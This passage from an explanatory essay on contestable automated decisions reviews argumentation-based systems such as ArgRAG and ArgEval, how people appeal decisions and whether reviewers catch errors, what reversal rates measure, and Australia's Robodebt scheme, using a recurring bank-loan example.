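A language model that writes arguments from memory may make them up. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses passages from retrieved documents as its arguments. A search program finds five or ten passages about a claim. A language model labels each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, then marks which passages support or contradict each other. Every argument starts with a strength of 0.5, and the quadratic energy formula determines the result. Because passages can contradict each other in circles, the program recalculates the strengths until they settle.

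On a set of public-health claims, ArgRAG with GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages was right 89.8% of the time. The same model got 83.8% with no documents. With the other document-based methods Zhu and colleagues tried, it got at most 67%, apparently because irrelevant and contradictory passages misled it. With the older GPT-3.5, ArgRAG was only about one percentage point more accurate than using no documents. On political claims, using evidence from Reddit discussions, ArgRAG got about 80% with each of three models, compared with 73% to 77% without documents.

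A user can dispute a passage's score or its label. In Zhu and colleagues' example, ArgRAG accepts a health claim. A user who thinks one supporting study is poor and an opposing one is good changes the studies' scores to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The claim's score falls to 0.46, and the system rejects it. The correction is needed because ArgRAG starts every passage at 0.5, so a careful trial and an anonymous post have the same score until a user objects.

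If the model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG has no graph to calculate with and returns the language model's direct answer. A bank that copied this design would have to send such cases to a person. Otherwise, if the system found no relevant evidence about an applicant, the applicant would get a decision with no arguments to contest.

### One correction for many cases

These two systems build a new graph for every case, so they allow only local contestation. If the woman proves that the default isn't hers, the next applicant whose record wrongly lists someone else's debt still has to contest it from scratch. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval, published in March 2026, so that corrections carry over to later cases.

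Before any case arrives, ArgEval uses a language model to read the written guidelines for a type of decision and list the available options. For each option, the model writes a general graph of arguments, scores each argument, and attaches a condition specifying when the argument applies. An argument against brain surgery, for example, might apply only if the tumour involves a critical area or the patient's performance status is below 50 on a standard 100-point scale. When a case arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from its description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions those facts don't meet, and DF-QuAD scores what remains.

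Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines and nine treatments, and invented 360 patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of performance status, three tumour locations and two sexes. Sex should not affect the treatment. The researchers labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using a set of rules that an oncologist had helped to write and had reviewed.

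The table gives results for Qwen3-30B, one of the two language models used. A ranking score of 1 would mean the system put the treatments in the same order as the labels. The number of tokens the model generated during the whole test is a rough measure of the computation required.

| Method | Scores that fit the label | Ranking score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 86.3% | 0.953 | 5.4 million |
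| Argumentative LLM adapted to several options, best version | 86.2% | 0.974 | 21.7 million |
| ArgEval, best version | 88.2% | 0.977 | 1.4 million |
| ArgEval, worst version | 62.8% | 0.896 | 1.4 million |

ArgEval takes little compute because it reuses its graphs, but its accuracy is less dependable. Dejl and colleagues tried eight versions with each of two language models, and only two of the 16 matched the labels better than the plain model they were built on. With gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models, the worst version matched 44% of the labels. They suggest that a flaw in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to. A hospital would have to test versions on cases with known answers to find a good one.

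The measure of fit is also lenient. A score between 0.5 and 1 fits "recommended", one between 0.25 and 0.75 fits "maybe", and one between 0 and 0.5 fits "not recommended". If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that scored every treatment exactly 0.5 would fit every label, so the ranking score is a necessary check.

ArgEval fitted the labels better in all eight comparisons when each treatment started from a neutral 0.5 than when the model set the starting score, although its ranking score was better in only six. For claims, Freedman and colleagues had mostly found that a neutral start reduced accuracy. Dejl and colleagues' likely explanation is that a treatment that deserves a high score in general may still be wrong for a particular patient. If the same holds for loans, a bank might lose little by leaving out the unexplained starting score, and its decisions could be easier to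 contest.

### What happened after one patient's case

To test global contestation, Dejl and colleagues took a middling version of ArgEval, which fitted 80.1% of the labels, and examined its output for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. It correctly recommended a shorter course of radiotherapy with a lower total dose, but it ranked both surgery and a longer, higher-dose course above a suitable drug.

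The graph for the longer course included two correct arguments that older patients usually do better with the shorter one, but four arguments about fit patients outweighed them. The researchers raised the scores of the two arguments and lowered the scores of the four. For surgery, the graph contained the right warnings, but the model did not apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract.

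With these changes, ArgEval fitted 87.8% of the labels across all 360 patients, and its ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. A correction prompted by one case had improved the results for many others. The researchers had not retrained the language model, and they could say exactly what they had changed.

The size of the gain is partly due to the test. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a correction about the thalamus was bound to matter more than it would among real patients, whose cases vary far more. The people who made the correction had also designed the system and knew the right answers. A patient would be unlikely to know that the problem was in the description of a fact the system was meant to extract.

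A bank could use the same method for the woman's complaint, but it would have to generalise carefully from her case. "That record is another person's" is true of her file but false of most others, so it doesn't belong in a shared graph. The bank could instead add "The date of birth on the entry differs from the applicant's" as an attack on the default argument that applies only when the dates don't match. Later applicants with the same problem would then benefit without having to complain.

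### Does contestable AI need argumentation?

Several of the same researchers make a much broader claim for these methods in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024). They say a contestable system has to explain itself, receive grounds for an objection, interact with the person who objects, and change its decision-making if the objection succeeds. They argue that argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to do all four together, and cite existing work on explanations, revision and dialogue between agents as evidence.

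Leofante and colleagues illustrate their view with a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. People can object at different levels. A woman refused a loan could contest only that decision, by proving that her employer encouraged her to take a break for training. If she knows how the bank reasoned, she could object that its definition penalises parental leave. A regulator could challenge the definition itself without referring to any applicant. They point out that a list of influential features would show the woman only that career breaks counted, not that the bank had used them to decide whether her employment was continuous. This is a good reason to prefer systems that show their steps.

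But it isn't a reason to prefer argument graphs in particular. The bank in the example uses three ordinary if-then rules, with no attacks, supports or scores. It can display them, hear an objection and add an exception for parental leave. GRACE, which reasons with ranked rules, can also revise its logic after an objection. A scorecard meets the same requirements if the bank has an appeals procedure. The title of Leofante and colleagues' paper overstates their evidence. They themselves say that other formal methods could help with parts of the problem, and that a complete system of the kind they describe will take considerable engineering.

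The argument is stronger when a decision involves many competing considerations and nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) makes this case for law, where general rules hold until someone establishes an exception and lawyers disagree about values as well as facts. People can add an objection to an argument graph in roughly the form they would normally make it, as a reason against a particular reason. With a scorecard, somebody first has to turn the objection into points. Prajescu and Confalonieri say the remaining work includes validation in real judicial settings.

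### What the graph doesn't explain

An argument graph faithfully explains how the program got from the scores to the decision, because the program calculated the decision from that graph. It doesn't explain why the language model produced those arguments and scores. They are inputs to the calculation, and no architecture guarantees that its inputs are correct.

A score may depend on something the argument doesn't mention. Suppose a model that has read the whole application rates "The loan is large for her income" at 0.5 when the applicant is called Smith and at 0.7 when she has a foreign name. In the second case, the graph would show 0.7, and the calculation from it would be correct. An auditor could detect this by submitting the same application under several names and comparing the scores. ArgEval is less vulnerable to this because its model scores the arguments before it sees any applicant.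 A name could still affect which facts the model extracts, but applicants can check those facts.

The model may also leave an argument out. Freedman and colleagues' system generates at most one supporter and one attacker for each argument, so an applicant's second-best reason may never appear. Readers can dispute the arguments in the graph, but they have to think of any missing ones themselves.

Running the system twice can also produce two different graphs. DF-QuAD always gives the same answer for the same scores, but Freedman and colleagues used a setting that makes the language model's text partly random. The bank therefore has to store the graph it used. If it generated a new one when the woman complained, she might dispute arguments that had played no part in her refusal.

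Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every argument should carry a pointer to the passage it came from, much as Moghaddam's graphs link claims to evidence. Such a pointer can't explain why the model rated a default 0.7.

### Winning with bad arguments

The formal guarantees that protect an honest applicant also protect a dishonest one. An applicant who really did default can also enter the argument "That record is another person's", and if it gets a score of 0.9, he will get the loan. Neither DF-QuAD nor the properties that Freedman and colleagues prove depend on whether an added argument is true.

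He may not need a convincing lie, because weak arguments add up under both rules. If he leaves the default alone and adds five trivial arguments in his favour, such as "He is punctual" and "He is seldom late", each with a score of 0.2, DF-QuAD raises the loan's score from 0.375 to 0.51 and the bank grants the loan. Quadratic energy gives 0.57. Some of the five may be the same argument in different words, but both rules count each version separately.

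The bank can do the same. Suppose it answers the woman's rebuttal with "The name on the record matches hers" and gives that argument 0.9. Her rebuttal falls to 0.09, the default argument recovers to 0.64, and the loan drops to 0.39. The bank's reply is true but doesn't address her point, since the matching name caused the mistake. Whoever may add the last argument has a large advantage, so Vasileiou and colleagues ask for agreed rules on who starts the exchange, when it ends and how the parties settle disagreements.

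*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) gives each attack and support its own weight and describes how to calculate weights that would give an argument a desired strength, if that strength is attainable. An honest applicant could use this to find the link most worth disputing, but it is equally useful to someone looking for an excuse for the result he wants. A change to a weight should therefore need a reason other than that it would produce a loan.

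Leofante and colleagues cite 2015 work by Kontarinis and Toni on identifying malicious participants in such debates. Argument schemes, which are templates with standard critical questions, can also offer some protection by restricting what counts as a relevant argument. The scheme for glioblastoma, which Dejl and colleagues developed with a domain expert, includes questions about whether the patient has any contraindications, whether the guidelines establish a net benefit, and whether a better alternative exists. Similar questions about a loan would exclude "He is punctual." But schemes don't always help. With gpt-oss-20b, including the scheme raised ArgEval's fit from 69% to 80% when the graphs were shallow but lowered it from 85% to 70% when they were deeper.

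The simplest safeguard is to let an applicant add any argument she likes but not score it. Someone with no stake in the outcome should score the arguments after looking at the evidence, and should merge those that repeat each other. Shared graphs need more care, because a bad argument added to one affects every later case that meets the argument's condition. The operator could try each proposed change on past cases first. A suitable test, based on Dejl and colleagues' definition of global contestability, is whether the change improves decisions about other cases by a measure chosen beforehand. Dejl and colleagues used an oncologist's rules to get the right answers for 360 patients. A bank has no such answers for the people it refused, so it could apply the test only to applicants who got a loan.

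### Leaving the weighing to a person

Some researchers would rather have no automatic verdict. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which a system presents several possible answers, with the evidence for and against each, and a person decides. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who received a recommendation with an explanation tended to follow it or dismiss it without much thought. Yin and colleagues hope that people who have to compare the evidence will think harder.

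Yin and colleagues suggest using argument graphs to rank possible answers. In their illustration, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, gets 0.31. Yin and colleagues also set out principles for such rankings, for example that two options with the same evidence must rank equally and that new evidence for an option must never lower its rank. Several existing rules satisfy these principles, but they say it is unclear whether any existing rule also keeps the ranking stable when scores change slightly. That stability matters a good deal if a language model estimated the scores.

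They regard the ranking as the system's preference, not a decision. A busy doctor may not make that distinction, and a treatment at the top of a list looks much like a recommendation. Showing the arguments without the totals would be closer to Miller's original idea.

At the bank, a loan officer would see the arguments for and against lending to the woman and decide for herself. She might notice that the default has someone else's date of birth on it. If she missed this and refused the loan, the graph would record only the arguments she was shown. To contest the decision, the woman would need the officer's own reasons, which the officer would have to write down.

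User studies are needed to show how well people can use these graphs. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for this kind of reasoning, so such studies are at least practical. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations of their method, and Dejl and colleagues leave studies of ArgEval's users to future work. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies by Yurrita and colleagues as evidence that being able to contest an AI system affects how fair people think it is, but a person can think a procedure is fair and still miss the error in her own case. Vasileiou and colleagues want to know whether checking and correcting an argument graph takes longer than doing the work without it, how easily people find the mistakes, and whether people using the system make fewer errors than the person or the system would alone.

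## What happens when people challenge automated decisions?

Even if the bank's software could process the woman's objection and recalculate her risk in a second, she would first have to learn that she is allowed to object, find the right form, get proof from the credit bureau before the deadline, and reach an employee with the power to overrule the model. If she won, someone would still have to find out how a stranger's debt got into her file, or other applicants would have the same problem.

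Many people run into trouble early in the appeal process. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, which covered moderation by both people and software. Some platforms had no review process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had difficulty, often because the platform gave no instructions, and some complained that they never got a reply.

### The parts of a working appeal

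*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research published between 2016 and 2021 and sorts its proposals into five features of a system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The table applies them to the bank, using illustrative examples.

| Part of the framework | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | An outside body runs a second model, and a person reviews any case where the two models disagree. |
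| Feature: interactive control | A loan officer can correct an input or override the score. |
| Feature: explanations | The letter gives the grounds for refusal, says why they are good grounds and explains how to object. |
| Feature: requests for human review | The applicant can argue her case to a person who can reverse the decision. |
| Feature: tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can read how the bank built and tested the system. |
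| Practice: safeguards before development | The bank assesses possible harms and won't accept a system that has no route for appeals. |
| Practice: open dispute during development | Borrowers argue with the developers about which data should count. |
| Practice: quality assurance during development | The bank tests for bias and collects feedback before launch. |
| Practice: quality assurance after launch | Staff monitor outcomes and use appeals to find faults. |
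| Practice: risk mitigation | The bank teaches employees and applicants what the model can't do. |
| Practice: third-party oversight | A regulator or civil society group keeps checking the system. |

The woman needs the reviewer more than she needs the second model, which would count the same default. Alfrink and colleagues point out that a reviewer at the end of the process may be a poor safeguard if they lack the authority to depart from the model's output or see only what the model saw. They also want appeals to involve a real exchange of arguments, so they think machines can't handle appeals alone. Because a human reviewer may be biased and make matters worse, they recommend comparing the results of human and automated decisions.

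Appeals also shift work onto the people the system has harmed. The framework's remedies include letting people speak directly to the decision-maker or have someone represent them, and publishing past appeals so they can compare their treatment with other people's. These are mostly proposals from theoretical papers, and the same researchers noted a year later that the framework had not been validated.

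Organisations that might have to run appeals against automated decisions have been vague about how those appeals would work. In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on draft ethical principles for AI, one of which was contestability. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed it or related ideas such as redress. Most expected appeals to follow the procedures that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. None described in any detail how a person would start an appeal. National Australia Bank warned that a human who remade a decision could introduce bias, and that the result might not be reproducible. A forum at the accounting firm KPMG wrote that the burden of contesting shouldn't rest solely with victims. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence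 of what people on welfare or with poor credit would want.

### Feeling fairly treated and finding the error

Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports an experiment about a refused loan. Each of 267 participants read one of 24 versions of a story in which a bank's algorithm turns down an applicant called Kim. The versions varied in four ways:

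- The bank either explained how each factor affected the result and what would have changed it, or only listed the information it had asked for.
- The process was either fully automated or had an employee who stepped in when the algorithm's confidence was low.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and add information for the same decision-maker to consider, or could ask a new person to decide afresh.
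- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Participants thought the bank had informed Kim more fairly when it gave the explanation, and that the procedure was fairer when Kim could appeal. The two kinds of appeal did about equally well. The employee made no detectable difference, and a further statistical test gave moderate support for there being no effect. In later studies, however, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. It mattered who the people were, what type of model they used and where the data came from.

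Participants thought Kim had more of a say with an appeal than without one, but still not much. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with a chance to object and −0.65 with a new human decision-maker.

All these results concern how fair a story seemed to people with nothing at stake. The story contained no planted mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation would have helped anyone find one.

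Clarity alone may not be enough. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which clear models did not improve people's decisions. Participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help, and those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in. But they were judging strangers' apartments, whereas the woman at the bank knows which debts are hers.

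A better test for appeals would give people files about themselves, some with a known error and some without, and vary the accompanying letter. Researchers would count both the errors people found and the objections they made to correct files. Without the correct files, a letter that only made people more suspicious would look like a success.

### What wrongly suspected people ask for

Yurrita Semperena also interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each imagined getting a letter from the city accusing them of an illegal holiday rental. An information sheet described the system behind the accusation, based on one from Amsterdam, and listed what had raised the risk score, such as "Street code +3.87".

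Everyone first wanted to know why the system had picked them out, and they could not tell from the numbers. One participant answered, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." People wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and to see the evidence that they had broken it. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether it applied to them.

Participants' situations affected what they would contest. A person with a rental licence could send the city a copy, so they had little reason to care how the algorithm worked. Some participants began to question the system itself when they imagined never having rented out the home, because that is hard to prove. Even then, those who knew little about AI mostly saw no use for technical details. Only people with experience of fairness in AI thought they could use information about the model and its development.

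Participants preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Several thought that challenging the algorithm would take a group, since one person's letter can't show a pattern. They also agreed that it was not their job to correct the city's mistakes. One suggested that the city talk to people before sending any warning, so they could clear up a misunderstanding before there was anything to appeal.

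All the participants had university degrees and were used to digital platforms, and most lived in the Netherlands or Spain. People who find official letters difficult would probably need more help than these participants did.

### Complaints that don't reach the model

Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to check whether drivers have paid for parking. Software reads the number plates and looks them up in a national register. If the driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photographs to see whether the software misread the plate or the driver was, for instance, unloading. In doubtful cases a colleague goes to the spot by scooter. A driver who gets a fine has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs.

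This is a good procedure for a simple dispute, because the driver and the city can look at the same evidence. According to *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), the city added the human check after the cars were in use, once it realised that some circumstances might justify an exemption. It also added the website later.

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI, after showing them a short film about an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish and that residents can challenge. The civil servants liked the idea of learning from complaints but described many obstacles. Departments pass reports to one another and often fail to act on them. The city had no way yet to use residents' feedback to retrain a model. When a new council changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that applies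 the old one.

Resolving appeals informally can hide faults in an automated system. The city's legal department phones people who have started an appeal, tries to find another solution and offers them the chance to withdraw. This may spare a driver a stressful case, but if the city doesn't record why drivers complained, a faulty camera could lead to a hundred such calls without anybody noticing that they share a cause.

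Several civil servants also worried about listening too readily to complaints. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often, so the city serves them better than is fair. A system that learned directly from these reports would send even more trucks to those neighbourhoods. Other interviewees said that a change prompted by one person's complaint may still be worth making if most residents benefit. A sensible compromise would be to treat each complaint as a reason to investigate, then check how common the fault is among people who didn't complain.

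### Lawyers who can't get at the software

Most people who appeal have no lawyer. Jin and Salehi's interviews with American public defenders show how hard challenging a decision can be even with one. Defenders often didn't know there was software to contest. Some believed that the police concealed their use of facial recognition and told the defence only that an eyewitness had identified the suspect.

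In other cases the information was in the file but the defender couldn't recognise it. A traditional DNA report might give the chance that a random person would share the defendant's profile. Software for complex DNA mixtures instead compares two explanations of the sample, such as "the defendant and two unknown people" and "three unknown people", and reports how much more likely the evidence is under one than the other. A defender who doesn't know the difference may never ask about the program.

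Defenders who did ask often found that the records didn't exist. One requested a company's bug reports and learned that there were none. Another said that police had to keep only the first eight of around 200 results from a facial recognition search. If the defendant was third and a better match was twelfth, nobody could discover that later.

The DNA software's result also depends on which explanations the laboratory compares. A defender might want to test whether the defendant's brother contributed to the sample. She usually can't run the program herself and has to ask the laboratory to do it, but some defenders said that laboratories told the prosecution about such requests. In that case, she would have to reveal her strategy to the prosecution to get evidence for it.

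Jin and Salehi heard only from the defence side, and prosecutors or laboratories might describe some of these cases differently. The defenders had legal training, a court that could order disclosure and clients with a constitutional right to counsel, while a loan applicant has none of these advantages. But defenders were badly short of time. Jin and Salehi cite a report that some in New Orleans once had so many minor cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client.

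### Can a reviewer catch the mistake?

An appeal to a person helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also warned that a nominal human check can make a flawed system look legitimate.

Speed is part of the problem. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, using a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. According to the report, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report.

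People can do better than a program when they have information it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the callers' allegations and could look up the families' records, so they had grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit that information.

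This evidence comes from a real fault rather than a laboratory test, though from one hotline with experienced staff. It suggests that the bank's reviewer should see the credit entry and the woman's documents before the model's score. A reviewer who sees "14% risk, one default" first and has five minutes may just agree with the model.

### What a reversal rate measures

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. According to official figures reported by KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval in full or in part in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed.

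It is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all denials were wrong. But the people who appealed were not a random sample. If a is the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that the insurer reverses, and u the unknown share of errors among the rest, then

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

With a = 0.117 and r = 0.817, the first part is about 0.096. If every unappealed denial was right, the overall error rate was about 9.6%. If a tenth of them were wrong, it was about 18%, and if all of them were wrong, it was about 98%. We can't tell from the appeal figures which is closest to the truth.

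Even the 9.6% figure rests on the assumption that every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail. A doctor may win an appeal by sending a test result she left out of the original request. The insurer's first denial could then have been reasonable given the information it had, even though the patient needed the treatment all along.

The unknown share could be lower or higher than the share among appeals. Doctors probably appeal most often when they have a strong case, which would make the remaining denials more accurate. But a very sick patient with no family to help may give up on a strong case. Appeals that require time and skill also come disproportionately from people who have both, like the residents who report rubbish in Amsterdam.

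Estimating the error rate requires reviewing decisions that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department came close to this in a 2022 report. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anybody had appealed them. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but at the number of denials issued in 2023, it would mean more than 400,000 wrongful denials a year.

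A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The patients' lawyers alleged an error rate of 90%, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. But they also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the successful appeals establish errors in only about 0.18% of denials. UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't make coverage decisions. KFF's national figures don't show how much software contributes to denials, because they don't separate denials that involved an algorithm from those that didn't.

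Online platforms receive many more challenges. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to hear complaints about moderation. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. This total also includes both automated and human decisions. The reversal rate doesn't show that platforms are more accurate than health insurers, because users can often appeal the removal of a post with a few clicks. That makes people with weak cases more likely to try, which lowers the rate.

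An organisation could do its own sampling cheaply. If a bank's reviewers re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen refusals that nobody had appealed and found wrong data in 50, the rate among all such refusals would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The reviewers would have to contact the applicants, though, because the woman's file looks normal to anybody who doesn't know that the default isn't hers.

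### Robodebt

While the Australian government was collecting comments on contestability in 2019, it was also running the scheme known as Robodebt, the system mentioned earlier that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the year. It used no machine learning. The government piloted it in 2015 and expanded it in 2016.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The tax office's records would show A$26,000 for the year. The system would divide that by 26 fortnights, count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and calculate a debt.

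Before the scheme, officials had usually investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers. Under Robodebt, people had to explain the mismatch themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't or didn't respond, the department used the average. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and left out the number of a dedicated helpline. Some people first learned of the debt when a debt collector contacted them.

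The method was unlawful because entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't prove. In July 2023, a Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began, and that officials had misled the Ombudsman during his investigation.

People challenged their debts, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the department couldn't establish a debt by averaging alone, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The department accepted the result for those individuals but kept using the method on everyone else. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, whose decisions are public, but didn't. Decisions at Carney's level were not public, so other people with the same kind of debt generally couldn't find or cite his rulings.

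The scheme lasted more than two years after that first ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which removed the need for a judgment. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and that November the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

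The most serious gap was in justificatory transparency. The government never gave claimants a legal ground for treating an average as proof, and the departments kept internal the advice that contradicted this practice. Inspectability was poor for claimants, although, as Vredenburgh's argument showed, one sentence about the method would have exposed the fault. Local contestation was formally available and worked for people who had old payslips or reached the right tribunal member. Global contestation failed completely because a successful appeal changed nothing for other claimants.

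A program that could not issue a notice without evidence of earnings for each fortnight would have blocked nearly all of these debts. One that turned tribunal rulings into new rules, roughly as GRACE does with its advisor's objections, could have ended the averaging in 2017. But the department would have had to install the check or enter the ruling. It already knew about the legal problem and could have abandoned the method at any time without new software.

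Publishing the tribunal's decisions would probably have done more, because any claimant, welfare lawyer or journalist could then have read in 2017 that averaging didn't prove a debt, regardless of what the department did with its computer systems.
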